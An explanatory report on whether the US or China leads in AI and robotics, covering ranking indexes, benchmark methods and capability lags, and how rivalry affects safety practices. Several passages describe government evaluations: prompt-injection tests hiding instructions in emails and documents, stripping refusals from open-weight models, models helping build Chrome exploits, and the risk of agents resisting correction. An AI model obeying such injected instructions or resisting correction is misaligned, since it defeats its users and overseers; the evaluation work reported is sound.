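# Which nation leads in AI and robotics, and how great-power competition shapes the safety of AI development

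## What does it mean for a country to lead in AI and robotics?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing an essay, fixing a computer program or recognising a face. Robotics means building machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the field, puts the United States and China far ahead of all other countries in AI development. China has moved well ahead of all other countries, including the United States, in factory robots.

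The two questions are which country is ahead and whether rivalry between states, above all the United States and China, makes AI development less safe. People in Washington already argue about both at once. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described China's progress as one of the most consequential unknowns in AI security. A day earlier, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. How much a country should worry about a rival depends partly on how close the rival is, so we need to define "close" first.

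### Four things a country can lead in

Most people who say that a country leads in AI mean that it has the best systems. They are comparing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. (A model is a trained program, made up of a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the output is useful.) Every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, according to an index that Epoch AI builds from many different tests. Using data that run to about the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

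The capability lag is the time between one country reaching a level of AI performance and another reaching it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. Such lags are estimates, and the positions of individual models can change within weeks. For example, Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by the middle of September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It dropped because American companies had released newer models.

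A country can also lead in the inputs to the next generation of systems: chips, electricity, money and skilled people. Specialised chips supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This gap is wider than seven months suggests, and it concerns the future more than the present because chips installed this year will train models that come out later.

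Different countries lead in different inputs to AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip inside them. China has the advantage in electricity. The news site SAN, in *The US is winning the AI race*, reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while the United States added 54. Not all of that power will go to data centres, but a country that can build power stations quickly is less likely to have to wait for electricity.

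A country can also lead by using AI most widely, even if it didn't invent the technology. The evidence on adoption is weaker. SAN puts AI adoption among American enterprises at 88%, mostly in technology, finance and professional services. It puts adoption in Chinese manufacturing at 67%, apparently close to double the American level in that sector, but cites no source for that figure. It doesn't define adoption for either percentage, so an office that pays for one chatbot subscription could count the same as a plant that has rebuilt its production line around AI.

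Another measure of leadership is whose models people use. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers use it over the internet. Chinese companies have leaned heavily towards open release. DW (2026) connects this to American limits on high-end chips, which led Chinese firms to focus on building dozens of open models with technology that was "good enough". Some of those models now run inside American businesses. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. "Wide" should be read loosely, because the committee was arguing for an American alternative and use that is hard to track is also hard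 to measure. Still, any assessment that places China behind in AI should mention that American companies build on its models.

Finally, a country can lead in making and deploying machines. China's lead is clearest here. Factories in China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, which was 59% of the world total and about nine times the almost 38,500 installed in American factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China's lead is narrower in making robots than in deploying them. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, or 55%, slightly down from 57% the year before, and foreign firms supplied the rest. These figures cover only factory robots, most of which do repetitive work such as welding and lifting, so we can infer little from them about who will build the best humanoid robot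 or how capable the software in any of the machines is.

An American official who says the United States is ahead and a Chinese official who says China is ahead can both cite accurate figures by using different measures. In published rankings that combine several measures into one score, the order of countries depends on how much weight each measure gets.

The four contests affect one another. The chip shortage that holds back China's best systems helped push its companies towards open models, which then spread abroad. Better AI also improves robots. The International Federation of Robotics expects advances in machine vision and easier programming to let robots do factory jobs they could not do before. A country with many factories full of robots has more places to test such software, and those factories are also potential customers for the country with the best software. We can only guess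 which of these advantages will matter more in ten years. SAN puts the United States "squarely in first place" for now but suggests that China's approach may prove more durable if the value of AI lies in how deeply an economy absorbs it.

### Why people call it a race

The usual goal in the AI race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how to recognise AGI and how far away it is. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, but since 2026 the Trump administration has also used the word for AI in general, so it may have that broader meaning in American government documents. Whether the American and Chinese governments are both trying to reach AGI or want different things from AI is a separate question.

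Competition can change behaviour even without an agreed finish line. Race dynamics are the incentives that push competitors to go faster, and perhaps to take more risk, because others might get there first. They affect companies as much as states. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, applies the term to the many laboratories now working close to the frontier and sees little prospect of the pressure easing soon. Its example is Z.ai, which sold shares to the public in January 2026. High scores on public tests directly affect the company's share price, which helps it raise money and maintain staff morale. Many laboratories, including American ones, respond to the pressure by buying training data aimed at the tests on which they are behind. This practice is not dangerous, but it shows how competition directs effort towards what it rewards, leaving other work to depend on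 some other source of support inside the company.

Governments face an additional source of pressure, which scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. When one state takes steps for its own safety, others feel threatened and respond in kind. American limits on chip sales are a likely example. An official in Washington may see them as a way to keep powerful computing out of a rival's armed forces. An official in Beijing may see them as an attempt to hold the whole country back, and conclude that China must make its own chips, whatever the difficulty. Washington may then take that response as proof that the limits were needed. This can happen even if neither official wants a conflict. The dilemma gets worse when states can't tell defensive steps from offensive ones, which is often difficult with AI because people can use the same model to find flaws in a computer network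 whether they want to repair it or break in.

### What safety covers

The word "safety" also needs a definition, because people use it for everything from biased hiring software to human extinction. The argument about racing mostly concerns four practices: testing models, safeguarding them against misuse, keeping AI systems under human control, and being willing to delay a release.

Testing means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves, preferably before its public release. Developers test their own models, and governments have also set up testing bodies, mainly CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the United Kingdom. A good test has to measure what a model can do separately from how it behaves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of several American models with the outer layer of safety filters switched off, to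 see the most that the models could do. It tested safeguards on the public versions, with the filters included.

Safeguards against misuse are measures that stop a model from helping someone do harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking who has access. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 requests that asked outright for help with malicious hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that called for turning a known flaw in the code behind the Chrome browser into a working attack, presumably because the tasks had no stated criminal purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models that CAISI tested.

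Open-weight models, including American ones, pose a further problem. Anyone who downloads the parameters can remove the training that makes the model refuse requests, and filters on the developer's servers can't prevent this. CAISI's results measure only how easily someone can misuse a model through prompts, so CAISI treats them as a lower bound on the risk of misuse. A developer also can't recall a published model once people have copies of it.

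Keeping systems under human control concerns the behaviour of the AI itself, and it matters more as companies build agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. One danger is that an outsider takes over an agent. CAISI tested for this by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the agent had to read. No publicly known attack of this kind worked on GLM-5.2, although the American closed models held out longer against attacks that an automated system kept improving. The other danger is that an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, or resists correction. This second danger is harder to test for, and it is the one that heads of state have begun to mention. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that President Xi Jinping urged both countries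 to make sure that AI "always remains under human control".

Another of the four practices is being willing to delay a launch. Suppose a company's testers find something alarming a week before release. Their tests will make no difference unless somebody is prepared to hold the model back, even if the company loses sales and perhaps its competitive position. This is probably the practice most exposed to competition, because a delay gives up the time that competitors are fighting over.

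The size of the capability gap matters for safety as well as for national pride. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be level overall with an American model from December 2025, and level in hacking ability with one from February 2026. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed American model and then, four or six months later, in a model that anyone can download and strip of its refusals, the American model's safeguards have given the world roughly that long to prepare. One can take that as a reason to use the months well or as a reason to doubt that caution by one side achieves much.

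### The contest so far

The main events, in order:

- **July 2017:** China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The US Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that cost less than comparable American ones and, as The Korea Times recalls, upset stock markets around the world.
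- **May 2026:** President Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and the two governments afterwards set up a joint Board of Trade.
- **September 2026:** The two presidents met again, in Washington, by which point their talks had produced an agreement to communicate better about the risks of AI.
- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, in Shenzhen, with their dispute over AI chips unresolved, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

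## How do published rankings order the countries, and why do they disagree?

The United States comes first in nearly every AI ranking, and China comes second in most rankings that focus on AI capability. The order below them varies widely. India is third in one well-known 2025 ranking and below 16th in another. These rankings, known as composite indexes, disagree mostly because their makers choose different measurements and combine them differently.

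### How to build an index

Someone who builds an index first chooses indicators, such as private investment or the number of research papers. Nobody can add dollars to papers, so the next step is to put the indicators on a common scale. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, describes one common method, min-max scaling. The country with the lowest value gets 0, the country with the highest gets 100, and the others fall in between in proportion:

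score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The builder then multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the indicator's importance and adds up the results. Stanford's researchers also grouped indicators into "pillars", gave each pillar its own weight, and divided each country's total by the number of indicators available for it.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose Country A has 100 million people and Country B has 10 million. The lowest value for each indicator is zero, and the highest values in any country are $100 billion of investment, 100,000 researchers and 100% of public services.

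| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | $90 billion (score 90) | $30 billion (score 30) |
| AI researchers | 60,000 (score 60) | 50,000 (score 50) |
| Public services that use AI | 20% (score 20) | 80% (score 80) |
| **Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%** | **67** | **46** |
| **Total with weights of 20%, 30% and 50%** | **46** | **61** |
| **Per-head total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%** | **23** | **96** |

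With half the weight on investment, Country A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 67 and wins easily. If the builder swaps the weights on investment and public services, Country B wins, although neither country has changed.

Country B also ranks higher if the builder keeps the original weights but divides investment and researchers by population. Country A then has $900 of investment per person, compared with $3,000 in Country B, and 600 researchers per million people, compared with 5,000. If Country B has the highest per-person values in the sample, it scores 100 on both indicators, while Country A scores 30 and 12.

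Real rankings also change when scores are measured per head. The United States scores 78.60 in Stanford's latest ranking, which uses national totals. Aigazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score* reports that the American score falls to 27.29 per head, behind Luxembourg on 46.84 and Singapore on 43.72. Totals are a better guide to which country can pay for an enormous training run, while per-head figures better indicate how far AI has spread through a country's economy.

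The choice of scale also affects the scores. Under min-max scaling, one very large value pushes every other country towards zero, so if American investment is many times everyone else's, the difference between France and Japan on that indicator almost disappears. NIPFP, an Indian public finance institute, deals with this by taking logarithms of patents and investment, which shrinks extreme values. It then gives its three components equal weight. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index is also a simple average, covering digital infrastructure, human capital, technological innovation and legal frameworks. Equal weighting is itself a judgement, in the IMF's case that a country's laws matter as much as its ability to innovate.

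### What the main rankings show

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is probably the ranking journalists cite most. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover 2024. The United States leads with 78.60, followed by China with 36.95, India with 21.59 and South Korea with 17.24, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The United Kingdom is fifth with 16.64.

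That edition also revised the rankings for 2023. The previous edition had put the United Kingdom third and India fourth for that year, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Stanford's team then cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23, as AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* explains. The new edition puts the United Kingdom sixth and India seventh for 2023. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* therefore describes India as climbing four places in a year, although it climbed only one if the two editions are compared as published.

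The Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media began and The Observer now publishes, has a different country in third place. Taiwan News lists the 2025 top ten as the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. The index's indicators cover implementation, innovation and investment. They combine scale (a country's total capacity) with intensity (its capacity relative to its population and economy), according to Security Informed's coverage of the 2024 launch. This combination helps Singapore but not India, which ranked tenth in 2024 and fell below 16th in 2025, the year Stanford moved it up to third.

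The Government AI Readiness Index, produced by the London consultancy Oxford Insights, instead measures how well governments harness AI to benefit the public. Its six pillars are policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience (The Astana Times, *South and Central Asia Steps Up AI Readiness*, 2026). China ranks only sixth, with 75.55 out of 100, just ahead of Singapore and South Korea (Cruz, *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, 2025). Japan is 14th and India 27th.

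China's position is similar in the ranking that IMD, a Swiss business school, published in November 2026. VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh* reports that the United States came first, Singapore second, the Netherlands third and Denmark fourth, with China seventh. China ranked first on the efficiency criteria and second on technology and infrastructure, so lower scores on other criteria must have reduced its overall rank. The Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland did well on governance.

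The Critical and Emerging Technologies Index, from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers five technologies, and AI counts for only a quarter of the score. Chronicle India's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* gives the other weights as 35% for semiconductors, 20% for biotechnology, 15% for space and 5% for quantum technology. The United States leads in all five, and China is second overall. According to Flanders-China's *US still ahead of China in tech race*, the Belfer Center gives considerable weight to public and private funding, an American strength that trackers of research output miss. One such tracker, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) Critical Technology Tracker, compares countries by their highly cited research papers. Leaving out funding helps China, so the difference between ASPI's results and Harvard's does not show that one country has overtaken the other.

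The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a Chinese state institute, has also ranked the United States first in all seven years of its index. The 2026 scores were 78.44 for the United States and 60.49 for China, according to 刘 (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. China's score is about 77% of the American score here, compared with 47% in Stanford's ranking. The institute also calculates that the gap narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025, even though the gap in venture capital widened. A state institute has an obvious reason to flatter China, so its ranking of the United States first is more convincing than its estimate of how close China is.

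| Index | Latest edition | Countries or economies | What goes into it | China's place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Stanford) | November 2025 | 36 | 23 indicators | 2nd | AI Spectrum India, Outlook Business |
| Global AI Index (The Observer) | 2025 | 93 | 108 indicators | 2nd | Taiwan News |
| Government AI Readiness Index (Oxford Insights) | December 2025 | 195 | 69 indicators | 6th | The Astana Times, Cruz |
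| Critical and Emerging Technologies Index (Belfer Center) | June 2025 | 25 | Five technologies | 2nd | Chronicle India |
| World Digital and AI Ranking (IMD) | November 2026 | 70 | 88 criteria | 7th | VietnamPlus |
| Global AI Innovation Index (Chinese state institute) | July 2026 | 46 | 41 indicators | 2nd | 刘 |

Much of this disagreement arises because the rankings measure different things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes of AI development and adoption from indexes of governance, ethics and democratic values, and notes that a few cover both. The United States can even lose first place when a ranking measures something else. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece that introduces a ranking of AI use across the whole economy, puts China first, South Korea second and the United States tenth.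 It argues that AI creates little value until it runs factories, ports and hospitals. That view is reasonable, but it largely determines the result, because a ranking built on it will favour countries with a lot of industry.

### The countries behind the top two

South Korea ranks most consistently in this group, placing fourth in Stanford's ranking, fifth in the Global AI Index and eighth in Oxford Insights'. It produced five notable AI models in 2025, far fewer than the two leaders but more than almost any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 1* (2026). It also has more AI patents per head than any other country.

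Singapore is a small, rich state with good infrastructure, so it does well when an index adjusts for size. Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* also credits its strategic investments. Japan usually ranks lower, but in October 2026 the consulting firm BCG moved Japan and South Korea into its top tier of AI-ready economies, alongside Canada, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* attributes Japan's promotion to permissive regulation, spending on data centres and partnerships with large technology companies.

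India is the hardest country to place because its strengths and weaknesses are so far apart. *India's AI moment faces a compute and capital reality check* (Chaturvedi, 2026) reports that the 2024 Global AI Index ranked India second in the world for talent and 68th for infrastructure. India will therefore rank near the top of an index that gives a lot of weight to skilled people, but not of one that gives more weight to computing power.

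The United Kingdom and France usually lead in Europe. In the Chinese institute's index, the United Kingdom's score for venture capital rose by almost 35 points in 2025. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025) ranks France ninth overall and sixth in AI, and describes it as often performing strongly for its size but remaining well behind the United States and China.

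The United Arab Emirates has a much smaller economy than most of these countries, but it develops its own models, the Falcon series. According to Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, a 2026 World Bank report also praised the country for attracting AI talent and for rapid adoption. Russia is outside the top ten of the Global AI Index and, according to GS Times' *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*, scores below India in the Belfer Center's index, so its military importance is a poor guide to its position in AI.

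### What an index can and can't tell you

All these rankings are open to the objection that their weights are arbitrary, since there is no independent measurement of "AI leadership" to check them against. The makers largely accept this. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* states that its default weights reflect its team's own assessment of what matters, and it lets users change them. Vanessa Parli, one of the tool's developers, explains in Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* that people hold different views of what defines a country's standing in AI. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* also has sliders for changing the weights. Adjustable weights work well for researchers who open the tool, but they do less for people who see the ranking in a headline, which nearly always uses the default weights. A range of plausible ranks for each country would help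 those readers more.

Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. In Stanford's ranking, the United States leads China by almost 42 points and South Korea leads the United Kingdom by 0.6, yet both pairs are one place apart. A small revision to one indicator could put the United Kingdom ahead of South Korea. BCG partly avoids this problem by sorting economies into six groups.

Some indicators are also easier to improve than what they are meant to measure. BCG gives credit for having a national AI strategy, which a government can publish without carrying out. Oxford Insights noted that Türkiye had left some earlier commitments unfulfilled but still ranked it second in its region. Its index also includes public sector adoption, which should limit how much a country can raise its score through documents alone. IMD takes 37 of its 88 criteria from a survey of executives, which can capture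 things that official statistics miss, but executives in different countries may judge by different standards.

None of these indexes is a good guide to who has the strongest AI system. Stanford's latest ranking uses data from 2024, and Stanford HAI plans an update by the end of 2026, but the best models can change within weeks. A bigger problem is that the indexes add up scores, so a high score for talent makes up for a low score for infrastructure. A company training a frontier model needs both, and extra engineers can't replace missing chips. The indexes also cover a whole country, including its laws, patents and universities, while the strongest system comes from a single company. If a Chinese company released the best model in the world next week, China's score in most of these rankings would barely change.

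Indexes are more useful for comparing breadth, such as whether countries have the workforce, infrastructure and institutions to spread AI through their economies. Even then, the separate scores are often more useful than the total. An Indian minister deciding where to spend money will learn more from India's ranks of second for talent and 68th for infrastructure than from its overall rank of tenth.

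## Whose best AI models are more capable, and by how much?

American companies have the most capable AI models. During 2026 the best Chinese models were usually about four to eight months behind, though the gap was much smaller in some kinds of work and larger in others.

Two estimates from the spring of 2026 of the gap between American and Chinese models seem to contradict each other, because the organisations behind them compared models on different kinds of work. In April, Stanford HAI wrote that the performance gap had "effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7%. On 1 May, CAISI published its estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was eight months behind the leading American models. The 2.7% figure is much less informative than it looks.

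### What a 2.7% lead means

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare models. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The difference between two ratings predicts how often people will prefer one model to the other:

chance that people prefer model A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

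Here d is A's rating minus B's. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, so the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.0975)), or about 56%. This means users comparing the two models would pick the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

Stanford HAI got 2.7% by dividing 39 by 1,464. This percentage means very little because the zero point of the Arena scale is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. Arena's predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predictions, but it would reduce the American lead to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise the lead to 8.4%.

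Journalists read the figure as a measure of ability. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) described the United States as ahead in model performance "by less than three percentage points". It compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests in 2023, although the newer figure is a percentage of an Arena rating, which is a different unit.

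The gap on Arena has narrowed. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports that in May 2023 the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000. With a difference of 300 points, people would prefer the American model about 85% of the time. The fall from 85% to 56% in three years shows that Chinese models have become almost as pleasant to use for the things people ask on Arena.

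Arena users' requests are often fairly easy for a modern model, however. If two models can both write a decent cover letter, they will roughly split the votes, even if only one of them can repair a large, unfamiliar computer program. Arena ratings also have other problems. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argue that companies may be able to try out different versions of a model without the results being made public, and that training on Arena-style data can improve a model's performance on similar tests.

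### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers had little chance to train their models on two of the tests. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that only a few outside organisations may have seen.

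To combine the results, CAISI used a simple version of item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. The formula is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

In this formula, p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 tests, including some older ones. It gave each domain equal weight.

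CAISI then converted the abilities into a score, where every 400 extra points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The table shows CAISI's results from May and GLM-5.2's results from a July report.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 (US) | Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | GLM-5.2 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) | 39% |
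| Software engineering | PortBench (non-public) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
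| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| **All domains** | **Combined score** | **1260** | **999** | **800** | **No figure** |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that GPT-5.5 solved 14 times as many tasks. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 61% chance, and if DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 has about 93%. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is only slightly higher, at 99.8%.

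The models look equal in the mathematics rows because those tests are saturated, meaning that the models score too high for the results to show a difference in ability. The gap is 39 percentage points on the hacking challenges, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only 7 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, but 34 points behind on PortBench, a software test that is not public. PortBench may simply be harder, but we would also expect this pattern if developers prepare their models for public tests.

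The eight-month figure is the time between the releases of GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored similarly. The estimates from Stanford HAI and CAISI are compatible, because a model can be eight months behind on difficult tasks and still win 44% of the votes on everyday ones.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's comparisons put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking ability. The overall gap is two months smaller than it was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but part of China's apparent gain may come from a change of tests, because CAISI's July results do not include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench.

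Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding at its release, but in CAISI's tests it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The next Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, caused much more excitement when it was released on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Users on Arena preferred Kimi K3's web pages to those of the best American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Arena's general text ranking, Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less.

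Moonshot's own results were less dramatic. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 counted 35 tests for which the company had published results. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 therefore matched or beat Kimi K3 on 23 tests, even though Moonshot chose which results to report.

A week after the release, the British and American testing bodies published much less flattering results in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the code that powers Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious attacks let an attacker run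 any code they like on the target. The leading American models managed this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, so these results overstate what any of the models could do to a well-protected company.

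As in the tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their outer safety filters, so an ordinary customer could not get as much from them. The testers also called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests they could run. But a few missing tests would not explain a gap between 0 and 20 successes. Kimi K3 repeated the pattern from the spring, ranking near the top when people voted on web pages but falling far behind on a long, difficult technical task.

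### Turning scores into months

A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but it depends heavily on the method used to convert points into months. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The leading open-weight models in this period were Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of China and the United States. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

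The two answers differ partly because the frontier advances in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scored higher, which puts Kimi K2.6 about five months behind. But GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and if we treat that as equal to 151.6, the lag is eight months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the 1.6-point difference that adds three months to the lag is far too small to measure.

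UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) measures only hacking ability. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were suitable for someone with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one released five months before it. On longer tasks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. UK AISI therefore put the open-weight models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data to estimate a gap of four to eight months between open and closed models in general.

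In the autumn, two public rankings again showed very different gaps. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from about 15% earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Bloomberg compared scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines tests, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, a gap of 28% when calculated the same way.

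*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the Tom's Hardware article that reports the November scores, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to the outputs of American models. This forecast is weakly supported. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so its scores can't show by themselves that China has fallen further behind. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, close to the average lag before 2026.

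| What the estimate compares | Period or model release | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | From January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, general ability | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
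| GLM-5.2, hacking | June 2026 | 4 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, hacking | April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, general ability | August and September 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware |

### Reasons to doubt the estimates

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China, so it has an interest in finding that American models are ahead. Outsiders can't check its results on PortBench because the test is secret. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly. It also published findings that favour China, for example that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

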